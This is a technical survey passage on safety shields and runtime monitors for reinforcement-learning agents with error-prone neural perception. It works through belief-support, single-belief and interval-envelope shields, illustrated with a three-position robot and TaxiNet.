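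Suppose the three-position robot has stopped at the right edge, and its belief is 99% R and 1% L. Glare then makes the network output l. With the single estimates, Bayes' rule raises the belief in L to 47.6%. The next image has the same glare and gives the same reading, which raises the belief in L to 98.8%. The second image contains almost no new information, but the update treats it as fully independent evidence.

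Intervals do not solve this problem. Scarbro and Mangal's method lets the emission probabilities vary from step to step within their bounds, so it can handle a mild tendency for errors to repeat. But while the glare lasts, the probability of another l at the right edge may be close to 1, far above the upper bound of 0.078.

Retaking a picture has the same weakness. Păsăreanu and colleagues added a check that rejects images on which TaxiNet is likely to be wrong. The system then takes another picture and gives up after a set number of consecutive rejections. On the 82.1% of images that passed, heading accuracy rose from 70% to 76% and distance accuracy from 62% to 66%. Their model treats each new picture as independent of the previous ones, so three rejections in a row would have a probability of 0.6%, but in lasting glare they could be almost certain.

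Dependence can also make the intervals too narrow, since the Clopper–Pearson formula assumes the test images are independent. Cleaveland and colleagues collected 181,000 images from 500 simulated approaches to the obstacle, or about 360 per approach. If neighbouring frames tend to be misclassified together, these images contain less information than the same number of independent images. Taking one image per bin from each approach would be safer but leave far fewer images.

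### Which changes the table survives

A new controller or shield takes the agent to different states, or to the same states with different frequency. This control-based shift changes the network's overall accuracy but not the emission probabilities, because these are conditional on the agent's state.

If the robot in the three-position example spends equal time in each position, it is at the centre 83% of the time when the network outputs c. If a new controller keeps it at R 80% of the time and at L and C 10% each, the reading c is correct only 53% of the time, although Z(c|R) is still 0.09 and Z(c|C) is still 0.90. A table of per-state rates can therefore stay as it is, but a method that relies on the reading's overall accuracy would need new data.

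This holds only if the state includes everything relevant that the controller can influence. If a new controller spends more time at the outer end of the "far left" range, where the network makes more errors, the average error rate for that state rises. Cleaveland and colleagues' widening partly protects against this because it aims to cover every position in a bin.

Deployment shift is a change in the emission probabilities, caused for instance by new weather or a worn camera. It does not depend on the choice of controller, and per-state rates estimated before the shift no longer apply after it. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* reports that TaxiNet got the heading class right in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. For an aircraft that starts centred and straight with at least 90% probability, the paper's worst-case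 probability of failure over 40 steps was 3.0% if the light stayed bright and 55.1% if it stayed dark. A single table built from all the images gave 30.7%, which describes neither case. The table also ignores the persistence of darkness, since it in effect redraws the lighting at every step.

Scarbro and Mangal say that intervals give some protection against deployment shift because they leave room for rates that differ from the estimates. But an interval's width depends on the number of test images, not on how much the weather might change. A misreading rate that rises from 1% to 2% stays inside its interval with 100 images per position but not with 10,000, so more testing leaves less room for a real change. Once a rate leaves its interval, the shield's guarantee no longer applies.

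Before using the system somewhere new, engineers can check whether the old model still fits. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) first build Clopper–Pearson intervals from the original environment and calculate a safety bound from them. They then collect labelled images in the new environment. For each state, they treat every combination of emission probabilities as equally likely, then update that distribution with the new counts. The share of the updated distribution that lies inside the old intervals is the confidence that the old model still fits.

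If 100 new images for the robot's right edge give the same counts as before (1, 9 and 90), the confidence is about 99%. If fog changes the counts to 5, 25 and 70, the confidence falls to 1% or less.

Combining the confidence values for individual states into one is harder. Peper and colleagues consider the lowest value but prefer the median, because states with few new images can make the lowest value misleadingly small. The median is weak support for a safety claim, since up to half the states can have lower confidence, and the dangerous ones may be among them. Even the lowest value can overstate confidence in the table as a whole. If ten states each fit with an independent probability of 95%, the chance that all ten fit is about 60%.

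### Using the network's own confidence

A table treats a sharp image and a blurred one the same if the network classifies both as l. Schäfers, Krale and colleagues (2026), in *Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations*, avoid this by replacing Z(o|s) in Bayes' rule with the probability that the network assigns to state s for each image. They proved that this gives the same result as the ordinary update if the network's probabilities are exactly right. Their derivation assumes that all the states the camera can distinguish are equally common before the agent sees the image. A network trained mostly on centreline images may not satisfy this, because its probabilities can reflect how common each position was in training. The method can therefore be sensitive to control-based shift in a way that a table of per-state rates is not.

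Real networks are also often overconfident, so Schäfers and colleagues rescale the probabilities to better match observed accuracy and add a separate measure of uncertainty. One version ignores an image if its uncertainty is above a threshold, and another gives images less weight as their uncertainty rises. When the agent ignores an image, it relies on its earlier belief, its knowledge of how the system moves and any other sensors.

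The tests measured reward, not guaranteed safety. In one test, an agent crossed a grid and had to recognise each cell from a photograph of a flower. It scored 56.6 with the basic method, compared with 57.8 with perfect perception and 45.1 with a method that used only the current image. Ignoring uncertain images lowered the score to 52.3. When the researchers added noise to the images, the version with a threshold still did better than an agent without a camera in every experiment.

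The weakest results under noise came from a simulated road junction, where the network often misread noisy traffic-light images with high confidence. The uncertainty measure can't flag such errors, and the method doesn't bound how often they occur. A table of per-state rates would count them like any other misreading, provided the test images included the same noise.

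## Can a shield work from a list of possible states, or from one best estimate?

A single reading can be badly wrong, but the agent also has its earlier readings and a record of its own actions. A shield can summarize this history in two fairly simple ways. It can keep only the belief support, which is a list of the states the agent might be in, without probabilities. Or it can keep a single belief, calculated with Bayes' rule as if the estimated emission probabilities were exact.

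### Tracking what is possible

Carr and colleagues built their shield on the belief support, using an algorithm that Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020) had described in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*. After each action a and reading o, the shield updates the old support B to a new one, B′:

B′ = all states that a can reach from some state in B and in which o is a possible reading

Suppose a robot in a corridor moves one or two cells per command and can detect only whether it is at the exit. It starts in cell 1 and drives right twice. The support is {2, 3} after the first move and {3, 4, 5} after the second. If the exit is in cell 4 and the robot doesn't detect it, the support shrinks to {3, 5}.

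A support is winning if some controller that starts from it has zero probability of ever reaching a bad state. The winning supports form the winning region, as in a classical shield, except that the members of the region are sets of states. The shield allows an action only if every possible next reading leads to a winning support.

Because the limit on risk is zero, it matters only which transitions and readings are possible, not how likely they are. Two beliefs with the same support are therefore either both winning or both losing.

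Engineers can build the shield without knowing any probabilities. Carr and colleagues show that a shield against bad states remains valid as long as the model includes every transition the real system can make. Extra transitions only make the shield more cautious. If the agent must also reach a goal, the model's transitions must match the real ones exactly, because the model's only route to the goal might use a transition that the real system can't make.

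The theorem lets the model differ from reality only in its transitions, so the list of readings that can occur in each state has to be right, which is hard to ensure for a neural network. A misreading that never appeared in testing may still happen, and a shield that treats it as impossible will delete the true state from the support the first time it occurs. A cautious shield can instead treat every reading as possible in every state. Readings then can't rule out any state, so only knowledge of how the agent moves can narrow the support.

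The three-position robot has this problem. Each reading came up at least once in each position, so if the robot could be anywhere before the reading l, its support afterwards is still {L, C, R}. An allowed action has to be safe in all three positions. Only "steer right" is safe at the left edge and only "steer left" is safe at the right edge, so no action is allowed. If the robot's earlier movements had ruled out the left edge, the support would be {C, R}, and "steer left" would be safe in both positions.

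### Keeping a way forward

A rule that only forbids bad states does not prevent deadlock, because a shield can satisfy it by blocking every action. Carr and colleagues avoid this with a reach-avoid specification, which requires the agent to reach a goal with probability 1 and to have zero probability of reaching a bad state. Every support in the winning region then needs a path to the goal along actions that cannot take the agent out of the region, so the shield can always allow the first action on that path. This specification also excludes dead ends, where the agent is safe but can never finish its task.

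The shield can't make the agent head for the goal, so it guarantees arrival only if the controller is fair, meaning that it keeps trying every allowed action in any situation that keeps recurring. A controller that gives each allowed action a nonzero probability is fair, but the guarantee sets no limit on how long the agent takes. For tasks without a goal, Junges and colleagues require only that every support in the region has an action that keeps the agent in that region.

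### Learning behind the shield

Carr and colleagues tested the shield on six simulated grid tasks, such as crossing a field of traps or reaching a door before a faster robot catches the agent. The table gives the average number of safety violations across the six tasks for one learning algorithm, REINFORCE, which trained for 5,000 episodes. An episode can contain at most one violation.

| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
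|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out | 27 | 5 |

The zeros are unsurprising because the shield's model matched the simulator. They show that the software works, but not what happens when the model omits a possible reading. The last row is more surprising, because an agent that gradually lost its shield kept most of the safe behaviour, though without any guarantee.

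The shield also sped up learning in most tasks, because an agent that doesn't crash has more chances to find the reward. On the field of traps, an agent acting at random crashed after about 12 steps. With the shield, it could not crash and reached the exit after about 47 steps. Without a shield, giving the agent the belief support as an extra input helped less and did not prevent violations.

In the task with the faster robot, the shield made little difference. A random agent reached the door in about 1% of episodes without it and 8% with it. The shield can also lower the reward when episodes are short. In a task where a rover must manage its fuel, an unshielded agent often reached its goal in under 13 steps by risking an empty tank, while the shielded agent turned back to recharge and ran out of time.

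### Too many lists

A system with n states has up to 2ⁿ − 1 possible supports. Junges and colleagues counted 1.1 billion supports in a version of the trap task with 37 states, and 2.9 × 10¹⁷ in one with 65. The number of supports depends on how many states share a reading as well as on the total number of states.

The algorithm avoids listing all the supports by using a constraint solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of logical conditions. The solver looks for a simple controller that succeeds from some group of supports. The algorithm adds this group to the winning region and, in the next round, counts reaching any support in the region as success. Every intermediate region is valid, so engineers can stop early and use the region found so far. The algorithm needs to store only the largest winning supports, because a winning support remains winning when possible states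 are removed from it. For the 65-state task, it finished in 30 seconds, whereas a standard model checker ran out of memory.

Larger tasks still took too long. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) divides the model into parts, such as the four quadrants of a grid. Each part also includes the states just beyond its border, but treats them as end points. The algorithm computes a separate shield for each part, and at runtime the agent may take only actions that all the local shields allow. This keeps the agent out of bad states because every state it could enter next belongs to at least one part, and that part's shield blocks the move if the state is bad.

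| Task | States | Time for one shield | Time for a shield in parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traps, 10 × 10 grid | 101 | 598 s | 55 s |
| Traps, 20 × 20 grid | 401 | timed out | 1,605 s |
| Faster robot, 8 × 8 grid | 10,368 | 1,510 s | 213 s |
| Interception, 16 × 16 grid | 49,235 | timed out | 4,601 s |

The paper reports a gain of two orders of magnitude in the size of the environment. Its state counts support a smaller gain, since the largest model with a reported count has about five times as many states as the largest one solved as a whole. The paper gives no total count for the faster-robot task on a 16 × 16 grid, which the method also solved only in parts.

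Agents with the divided shield had no violations. They succeeded in 75% of runs during training, compared with 90% for a single shield and 25% for no shield, and both kinds of shield reached 95% after training. The safety theorem covers only the avoidance of bad states, so it does not rule out local shields that each allow some action but have none in common. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu chose the divisions by hand and leave automatic methods to future work.

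### When readings arrive late

A correct reading can also leave the agent unsure of its state if it arrives late. The shield has the state from a few steps ago and the actions the agent has taken since, but no information about what other road users have done since. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) presents a shield that allows an action only if the agent can still avoid every bad state, whatever the other road users did during the delay and whatever they do next.

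In one test, a simulated car approaches a crosswalk. In the model, a pedestrian can move one metre in any direction per half-second step, so after a delay of three steps the pedestrian could be up to three metres from the last observed position, and the shield makes the car brake earlier to account for this. The car never broke the safety rule, although rounding errors in the model occasionally left the shield with no allowed action.

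Another test measured how much this caution reduced performance. A robot collected treasures on a grid while a child chased it, and the shield had to prevent collisions.

| Delay in steps | Treasures collected | Interventions per 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.5 | 90.9 |
| 1 | 34.3 | 107.5 |
| 2 | 31.5 | 114.1 |
| 3 | 26.8 | 122.0 |

When this shield replaces an action, it picks the safe action with the best average distance from danger across all the states the agent could now be in. Cano Córdoba and colleagues also tried picking the action that would leave the agent able to tolerate the longest delay, and got similar results. Computing the crosswalk shield took 0.8 seconds without a delay and 119 seconds with a three-step delay. The method assumes that the old reading was correct, so it doesn't protect against misclassification.

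### One belief and a threshold

A support includes a state with a probability of 0.0001 in the same way as one with a probability of 0.49. Scarbro and Mangal found that this made the support shield useless on TaxiNet, where no support was winning and the shield blocked almost every run from the start. The problem came from imperfect perception, because an agent that knows its state can always stay safe in their version of the task. Their largest task, with 344 states, had too many supports to compute the shield.

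Their Single-Belief shield keeps the probabilities. It updates the belief after each action and reading, using the estimated emission probabilities, and then gives each action a score:

φₐ(b) = the sum of b(s) over all states s in which Ω allows a

This score is the probability, under the belief b, that the perfect-perception shield would allow the action. The Single-Belief shield allows the action if the score is at least β. The calculation takes microseconds, since it needs only one Bayes update and a sum for each action.

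For the three-position robot, a uniform prior and the reading l gave a belief of 93.8% for L, 5.2% for C and 1.0% for R. "Steer right" is safe at L and C, so its score is 0.99 (0.9896 before rounding). "Steer left" and "straight" score 0.06 and 0.05. With β = 0.95, the shield allows only "steer right", whereas the support shield left the robot stuck. Raising β to 0.99 would leave the robot stuck here too, because 0.9896 is below that threshold.

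The belief can also correct for a misleading reading. In the earlier case, where the belief assigned 90% to R and 10% to C, the reading l changed these to 64% and 36%. "Steer left" then scores 1 and "steer right" scores 0.36. The shield therefore blocks "steer right", which would take the robot off the taxiway, although a shield that used only the reading would have required it.

### Reweighting instead of blocking

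A threshold turns a gradual difference in risk into a yes or a no. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, instead make risky actions less likely. Their method applies to a controller that chooses actions at random with certain probabilities, and adjusts each of them:

new probability of a = old probability of a × P(safe | s, a) ÷ P(safe | s)

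Here P(safe | s, a) is the probability that action a is safe in the current situation, and P(safe | s) is its average over the controller's choices. A program of logical rules calculates these values from the outputs of a neural network. For example, suppose the network gives a probability of 0.8 that an obstacle is ahead of a car, and under one of the rules, accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9. Accelerating is then safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28.

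The adjusted controller is always at least as safe as the original, according to the model, but it can still be very unsafe. Suppose the three-position robot's controller chooses "steer left" 98% of the time and each other action 1% of the time. Using the scores above as the safety probabilities, the adjusted controller still chooses "steer left" 85% of the time, and the chance of a safe action rises from 7% to 19%. The Single-Belief shield would have enforced "steer right", which is safe 99% of the time. The soft shield's advantage is that it never gets stuck as long as the controller gives some probability to an action that might be safe.

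The soft shield also helps during training because its formula is differentiable. The learning algorithm can therefore adjust the controller through the shield and learn from the safety of every available action, including those the agent didn't take. Yang and colleagues tested this on two grid games and a car-racing game, with sensors that were more than 99% accurate. Their method, which also penalises unsafe behaviour during training, had 51% fewer violations than an unshielded agent and 24.5% fewer than a conventional shield that rounded each sensor value to 0 or 1.

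Their basic version looks only one step ahead and uses current sensor values instead of a belief built up over time. Looking three steps ahead in one of the grid games cut violations by about 30%. A single evaluation took 0.01 seconds with one step and 27 seconds with four. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) adds that writing rules that describe future steps exactly may be cumbersome.

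### What a single belief leaves out

The Single-Belief shield also plans ahead less thoroughly than a support shield. The table Ω is computed as if the agent will know its state from the next step onwards, so an action can score well even if it leads to readings so ambiguous that no later action reaches β. A support shield accounts for future readings when it computes the winning region. Scarbro and Mangal start from Ω anyway, because computing a shield directly over beliefs with uncertain emission probabilities scales poorly.

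A single belief also does not reflect how much data is behind each estimate. The robot's score of 0.99 depends on Z(l|R) = 0.01, which comes from one misreading in 100 images. The interval for that rate extends to 0.078. If the true value were 0.078 and the other two rates stayed the same, the score of "steer right" would be 0.92, and a shield with β = 0.95 should block it. The Single-Belief shield would calculate 0.99 whether the estimate came from 100 images or 10,000. An interval POMDP accounts for the amount of data by tracking a belief envelope, a set of beliefs that fit the bounds.

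## How does an interval POMDP decide whether an action is safe enough?

Scarbro and Mangal's main method, the Envelope shield, calculates the lowest score that the intervals permit for an action and compares it with the threshold β.

### The rule

An interval POMDP consists of lists of states, actions and readings, the known transition probabilities T, and two tables, Z⁻ and Z⁺, of lower and upper bounds on the emission probabilities. A table of emission probabilities Z is admissible if each entry lies between its bounds and each row adds up to 1.

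Given a starting belief and a history of actions and readings, each admissible table produces one belief through Bayes' rule. Different tables produce different beliefs, and together these form the set of beliefs that the history permits. As before, φₐ(b) is the probability, under the belief b, that the perfect-perception shield Ω would allow action a. The rule is:

allow a if φₐ(b) ≥ β for every belief b in the set

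If the intervals shrink to single numbers, the set contains one belief and the rule is the same as the Single-Belief shield's. If the true table is admissible, the set contains the belief of an agent that knows the exact error rates. So for any action the shield allows, the probability that Ω permits it is at least β, given everything the agent has observed.

This conclusion still holds if the shield checks a larger set than necessary. Extra beliefs can lower the lowest score but can't raise it, so they may cause the shield to block an acceptable action but never to allow an unacceptable one. The algorithm depends on this because it tracks a belief envelope that is simpler and larger than the exact set.

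The intervals also reduce the problem of zero counts in the test data. For a reading that never occurred in TaxiNet's 398 far-left images, a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 0 to about 0.9%. After such a reading, some permitted beliefs still allow for the aircraft being at the far left, and the shield must account for them.

### One unknown table or a changing one

The definition above assumes that perception has one fixed table of error rates, which engineers know only approximately. The Envelope shield also protects against a table that can change at every step, as long as each new table is admissible.

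Scarbro and Mangal's worked example shows the difference. It has two states, 1 and 2, and two readings, o and ō. The probability of o is between 0.7 and 0.9 in state 1 and between 0.2 and 0.4 in state 2. Suppose the system does not move, the belief starts at 50% for each state, and the agent receives o and then ō.

The belief in state 1 is lowest when this pair of readings is as unlikely as possible in state 1 and as likely as possible in state 2. If state 1 has a fixed rate p for o, the pair has probability p(1 − p), which is at least 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If the rate can change between readings, it can be 0.7 for the first and 0.9 for the second, which lowers the probability to 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. In state 2, letting the rate change raises the highest probability from 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 to 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32.

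| Emission probabilities | Lowest belief in state 1 | Highest belief in state 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed but unknown | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| May change at each step | 0.18 | 0.69 |

The range for a changing table always contains the range for a fixed one, so a shield designed for a changing table is safe in both cases but blocks more actions. Scarbro and Mangal chose this design partly so that the guarantee would hold however the errors vary within their bounds. It also saves computation, because the shield can update a compact summary and discard the history. A shield designed for a fixed table would have to track which rates it had used to compute each belief, or recalculate everything from the full history.

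*Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) examines this choice more generally for robust POMDPs, in which a set of permitted probabilities replaces exact ones. It describes such a model as a game in which an opponent called nature picks the probabilities that are worst for the agent. Nature's choice is called sticky if it cannot change later. For example, a dented rotor blade makes a delivery drone drift with an unknown but constant probability, so the choice sticks from the start. Wind varies over time, so its effect does not stick. A city that tries out several positions for its drone monitors before settling on one is an intermediate case.

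The distinction often doesn't matter for an agent that observes its true state. Garud Iyengar proved in 2005 that both assumptions give the same best guaranteed reward if the probabilities for each state and action can vary independently. Such an agent needs no memory, so nature gains nothing by changing its choice. An agent with partial observations does use memory, and nature can exploit this by choosing different probabilities after different histories. Bovy and colleagues constructed an example in which the best guaranteed reward is 66⅔ if nature must keep its choice and 65½ if nature can change it.

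The order of moves can matter much more. In another of their examples, the guaranteed reward is 150 if nature chooses before the agent acts, but 30 if it chooses afterwards. The Envelope shield is cautious here too, because its bounds cover every admissible table, including one chosen in response to the action.

Bovy and colleagues also classified six earlier methods for robust POMDPs. Four assume that the probabilities can change, and two assume that they are fixed. One of the four, published by Soroush Saghafian in 2018, defines its problem with a fixed model but solves the version with a changing one. Scarbro and Mangal's paper has the same mismatch between definition and algorithm, but they state and justify it.

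Most of this work concerns uncertain transitions, but Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, apply the distinction to readings. They ask how far the emission probabilities can move from their estimates before a finished controller's expected reward falls by more than a set amount.

In one example, a rover has to decide whether to cross a sandy corridor or take a longer, safe route. It can cross large, smooth grains or small, angular ones, but gets stuck in the other two combinations. The rover measures the size of the grains and then their texture. Suppose the grains are large and angular, so the corridor is impassable. If the rover has read the size correctly, misreading the texture as smooth sends it into the sand. If it has misread the size as small, the same texture error sends it the long way round, which is safe. If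 the texture error rate must be the same in both cases, a higher rate hurts the rover in the first case and helps it in the second. If the rate can depend on the history, nature can make it high in the first case and low in the second.

Kraske and colleagues proved that the tolerance they calculate for changing rates is never larger than the tolerance for fixed rates, so it is a safe substitute. Their algorithm for changing rates takes polynomial time, whereas the problem with fixed rates has no polynomial-time solution unless P = NP, and its known upper bound is exponential in the number of unknown rates. Their analysis assumes that a reading with an estimated probability of zero stays impossible, which Clopper–Pearson intervals do not need to assume.

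Robust planning goes further than shielding or analysis because it computes a new controller for the uncertain model. Kraske and colleagues describe the method in *Pessimistic Iterative Planning with RNNs for Robust POMDPs* (2024) as repeatedly picking a pessimistic model from the permitted set and finding a controller with limited memory for that model.

### Why the exact set is too large to track

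The shield must quickly find the lowest score over a set of beliefs. Linear programming is well suited to this because it finds the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum subject to linear constraints, even with thousands of unknowns. It works only on convex sets with flat sides. A set is convex if every mixture of two of its members also belongs to it.

Scarbro and Mangal argue that a Bayes update can turn a convex set of beliefs into a nonconvex one, because it multiplies by uncertain emission probabilities and then divides by an uncertain total. This can happen with a fixed table, because the same unknown rate p may enter the calculation several times, for instance as p and as p². The permitted beliefs can then lie along a curve, and a mixture of two points on a curve is usually not on it.

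If the table may change at every step, however, the updated set remains convex. Any mixture of two permitted new beliefs can be obtained by updating some mixture of the two old ones, with each emission probability still within its bounds. The shield uses this version, so the difficulty is the number of corners in the set.

Each corner of the set comes from setting every emission probability to either its upper or its lower bound. From a single belief spread over n states, one reading can produce up to 2ⁿ − 2 corners. That is 6 for the three-position robot but 65,534 for a model with 16 states, such as TaxiNet. Each corner can produce several more at the next reading, so the number of corners can grow exponentially with the length of the run.

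Similar exponential growth can occur when the agent sees its state but the transition probabilities are known only within bounds. *Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs* (Huynh, Parker and Feng, 2025) computes a table of allowed actions that meets a safety target for every permitted transition probability. If the method lists the corners of the set of permitted probabilities explicitly, the number of constraints can grow exponentially with the number of possible next states. Linear-programming duality avoids this by expressing the worst case with a number of constraints that grows only linearly.

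In one of their examples, a robot must reach its goal with probability at least 0.65. Their method allows only the fast route when each transition probability is uncertain by 0.1, but also allows a slower one when the uncertainty is 0.05. A table like this could serve as Ω when engineers do not know the dynamics exactly. The Envelope shield would then also need bounds on the transitions in its belief update, which currently uses exact values.

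### Updating the envelope

The Envelope shield replaces the exact set with a box, defined by a lower and an upper limit on the probability of each state. For TaxiNet, this means storing 32 numbers instead of tens of thousands of corners. A belief is in the envelope if its probabilities fall within these limits and add up to 1.

After each action and reading, the shield calculates a new box that contains every belief that could follow from those in the old box. In the two-state example, suppose the old box puts the probability of state 1 between 0.4 and 0.6, the system does not move, and the next reading is o.

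The update begins with the action. The agent doesn't know its state, but it knows where the action would lead from each state, so it can average these outcomes using its belief as the weights:

y(s′) = sum over all states s of b(s) × T(s, a, s′)

Here b is the old belief and y is the belief after the move but before the reading. The formula is linear, so it can go into a linear program unchanged. If the move took the system from state 1 to state 2 with probability 0.1 and never the other way, the range of 0.4 to 0.6 for the probability of state 1 would become 0.36 to 0.54. In the worked example nothing moves, so y equals b.

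Next, the shield finds the possible range of w(s), the probability of the received reading in each state s. It can sometimes narrow the original interval, because the probabilities of all the readings in a state must add up to 1. In the paper's example, the interval for o in state 1 starts as 0.65 to 0.95. But the other reading, ō, has a probability of 0.10 to 0.30 there, which leaves 0.70 to 0.90 for o. In state 2, the interval for o narrows in the same way, from 0.10 to 0.50 down to 0.20 to 0.40.

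Bayes' rule then multiplies the two quantities:

u(s) = y(s) × w(s)

Both factors are unknown, and a linear program can't contain the product of two unknowns. The remedy is a set of linear inequalities that Garth McCormick published in 1976. Suppose y lies between L and U, and w lies between w⁻ and w⁺. Then y − L and w − w⁻ are both at least zero, so their product is too. Multiplying out the brackets gives a lower bound on yw that contains no product of unknowns. The other combinations of limits give three more bounds:

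u ≥ w⁻y + Lw − Lw⁻

u ≥ w⁺y + Uw − Uw⁺

u ≤ w⁺y + Lw − Lw⁺

u ≤ w⁻y + Uw − Uw⁻

In state 1, for instance, y lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and w between 0.7 and 0.9. If y = 0.5 and w = 0.8, the true product is 0.40, and the inequalities allow any u from 0.39 to 0.41.

This slack does not affect the new envelope. Across all permitted values of w, the inequalities restrict u to the range from w⁻y to w⁺y, and every number in that range equals wy for some permitted w. The shield needs only the possible values of u, not the w that produces each one.

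Finally, Bayes' rule divides each u(s) by the sum of all of them, which is also unknown. Abraham Charnes and William Cooper showed in 1962 how to remove such a division. A belief depends only on the proportions between the values of u, so the program can rescale them until they add up to 1 and treat the scale factor as another unknown. With t = 1 ÷ (sum of all u) and ũ(s) = t × u(s), the new belief is simply

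b′(s) = ũ(s), where all the ũ(s) add up to 1

The program rescales its other unknowns in the same way, replacing y with ỹ = t × y. A limit such as y ≤ U then becomes ỹ ≤ U × t, which is still linear because U is a known number. The substitution adds no error.

The shield can now solve one linear program for the lowest possible value of each b′(s) and another for the highest. In a 16-state model, this takes 32 programs with 65 unknowns each, plus smaller ones to find L and U for every state.

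In the worked example, the probability of state 1 is lowest when the old belief is 0.4, o is as unlikely as possible in state 1 (0.7) and as likely as possible in state 2 (0.4):

0.4 × 0.7 ÷ (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.28 ÷ 0.52 = 7/13, or about 0.538

It is highest at the opposite limits:

0.6 × 0.9 ÷ (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.54 ÷ 0.62 = 27/31, or about 0.871

So the range of 0.4 to 0.6 becomes 0.538 to 0.871. Without tightened intervals, it would have been 0.464 to 0.934. If Ω allows an action only in state 1, the action's lowest score is 7/13, or about 0.538, so the shield allows it when β is 0.5 and blocks it when β is 0.6.

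To check an action, the shield solves one more linear program, which minimises φₐ over the new box. This one needs no substitution because the beliefs in the box are already normalised.

A box is the simplest envelope. Scarbro and Mangal define the update for any fixed list of directions. Each direction is a weighted sum of the state probabilities, and the shield records how far the set extends along it. More directions give a tighter envelope but require more linear programs. The method also works if the separate intervals for each entry are replaced by another convex, flat-sided set of emission probabilities, such as one that treats a whole row of the table jointly.

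### The three-position robot again

In the running example, the robot's belief after its last move gives one third to each position, and it then receives the reading l. The intervals for this reading, based on 100 test images per position, were 0.789–0.965 at the left edge, 0.010–0.143 at the centre and 0.00003–0.078 at the right edge. The requirement that each row add up to 1 does not narrow them. Since the belief before the reading is a single point, only the emission probabilities vary, and the update gives these limits:

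| Position | Single belief | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 93.8% | 78.1% | 99.0% |
| C | 5.2% | 0.9% | 15.3% |
| R | 1.0% | 0.003% | 8.9% |

Ω allows "steer right" at L and C. Its score is lowest when the reading l is as unlikely as possible in those two positions and as likely as possible at R. The prior of one third cancels out:

(0.789 + 0.010) ÷ (0.789 + 0.010 + 0.078) = 0.799 ÷ 0.877, or about 0.911

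The shield allows "steer right" at β = 0.90 but blocks it at β = 0.95, although the Single-Belief shield gave that action a score of 0.99. The lowest scores of "steer left" and "straight" are about 0.01, so at β = 0.95 the robot has no allowed action.

If engineers tested 1,000 images per position and saw the same proportions, the lowest score of "steer right" would rise from 0.91 to about 0.98. The single estimate would still be 0.99, so most of the gap between 0.91 and 0.99 comes from the small number of images.

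If the robot stays where it is, takes another picture and receives l again, the lowest score that the intervals permit rises to 0.990, and the shield would allow "steer right" even at β = 0.95. This assumes that the errors in the two pictures are independent, which they would not be if the same glare affected both.

The envelope gives a slightly lower figure for the second reading, 0.989. The box treats the limits on different positions almost separately, so it includes a belief with 8.9% at R and 13% at C. No admissible table leads to that belief, because R can reach 8.9% only when C is at about 1%. The box loses this connection, so the next update starts from a set that includes impossible beliefs. The loss of precision is tiny here, but it can build up over a long run with many states.

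### Sampling beliefs instead

Scarbro and Mangal also built Fwd-Sampling, a variant that needs less computation and solves no linear programs. It stores individual beliefs. At each step, it draws 100 random sets of admissible emission probabilities, uses them in ordinary Bayes updates of the stored beliefs, and keeps at most 500 of the results. It allows an action if the action's score is at least β under every stored belief.

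Every belief the sampling shield stores is possible, but it may not store the worst one. It can therefore allow an action that the exact rule would block, so it has no safety guarantee. The envelope errs in the opposite direction, by blocking actions that the exact rule would allow.

In the three-position example, sampling would probably work well for a single step. If the draws were uniform and independent, roughly one in three would put the score of "steer right" below 0.95, so 100 draws would almost certainly reveal the problem. Finding the lowest score is harder, because the worst belief usually lies at a corner of the set, and random draws rarely land near a corner when there are many states. The chance that all three emission probabilities fall in the worst tenth of their ranges is one in a thousand. With 16 states, it would be one in 10¹⁶.

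### How loose the envelope is

The exact lowest score lies between the envelope's figure and the lowest score among the sampled beliefs, so the envelope understates an action's safety by at most the gap between the two. Scarbro and Mangal measured this gap in 200 runs of TaxiNet with two samplers, one that drew new emission probabilities at every step and one that kept the same table of them for a whole run.

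| Sampled beliefs | Mean gap per action | Median gap per run | 90th percentile per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table may change | 0.0475 | 0.357 | 0.980 |
| Table is fixed | 0.0626 | 0.464 | 0.994 |

On average, the envelope scored an action about 0.05 lower than the sampler that used the same assumption. That is as large as the difference between thresholds of 0.90 and 0.95, so it can change whether the shield blocks an action. The much larger figures for whole runs suggest that the envelope becomes very loose in some runs and stays fairly tight in others.

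Comparing against a fixed table adds another 0.015 to the mean gap. Scarbro and Mangal use this increase to estimate the extra caution that comes from allowing the table to change when the real error rates are constant. By that estimate, about three quarters of the average gap would remain if the table were assumed fixed. Some of the rest may come from the samplers, because a sampler that misses the worst beliefs makes the envelope look looser than it is.

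### Monitors that warn instead of blocking

A runtime monitor also estimates danger from uncertain readings, but instead of restricting the controller, it raises an alarm, which can trigger a backup plan. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, van der Maas and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an autonomous plane approaching a runway where ground vehicles are moving. The monitor receives noisy estimates of the vehicles' positions and has to warn early enough for the plane to abort its landing.

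Their monitor uses an interval hidden Markov model. A hidden Markov model resembles a POMDP without actions: a hidden state changes at random and produces readings. The interval version puts bounds on the transition probabilities, and the designer can also represent uncertain readings in this form by encoding them as transitions. After each sequence of readings, the monitor calculates

risk = the highest probability of a safety violation within h steps, over all models that the intervals permit

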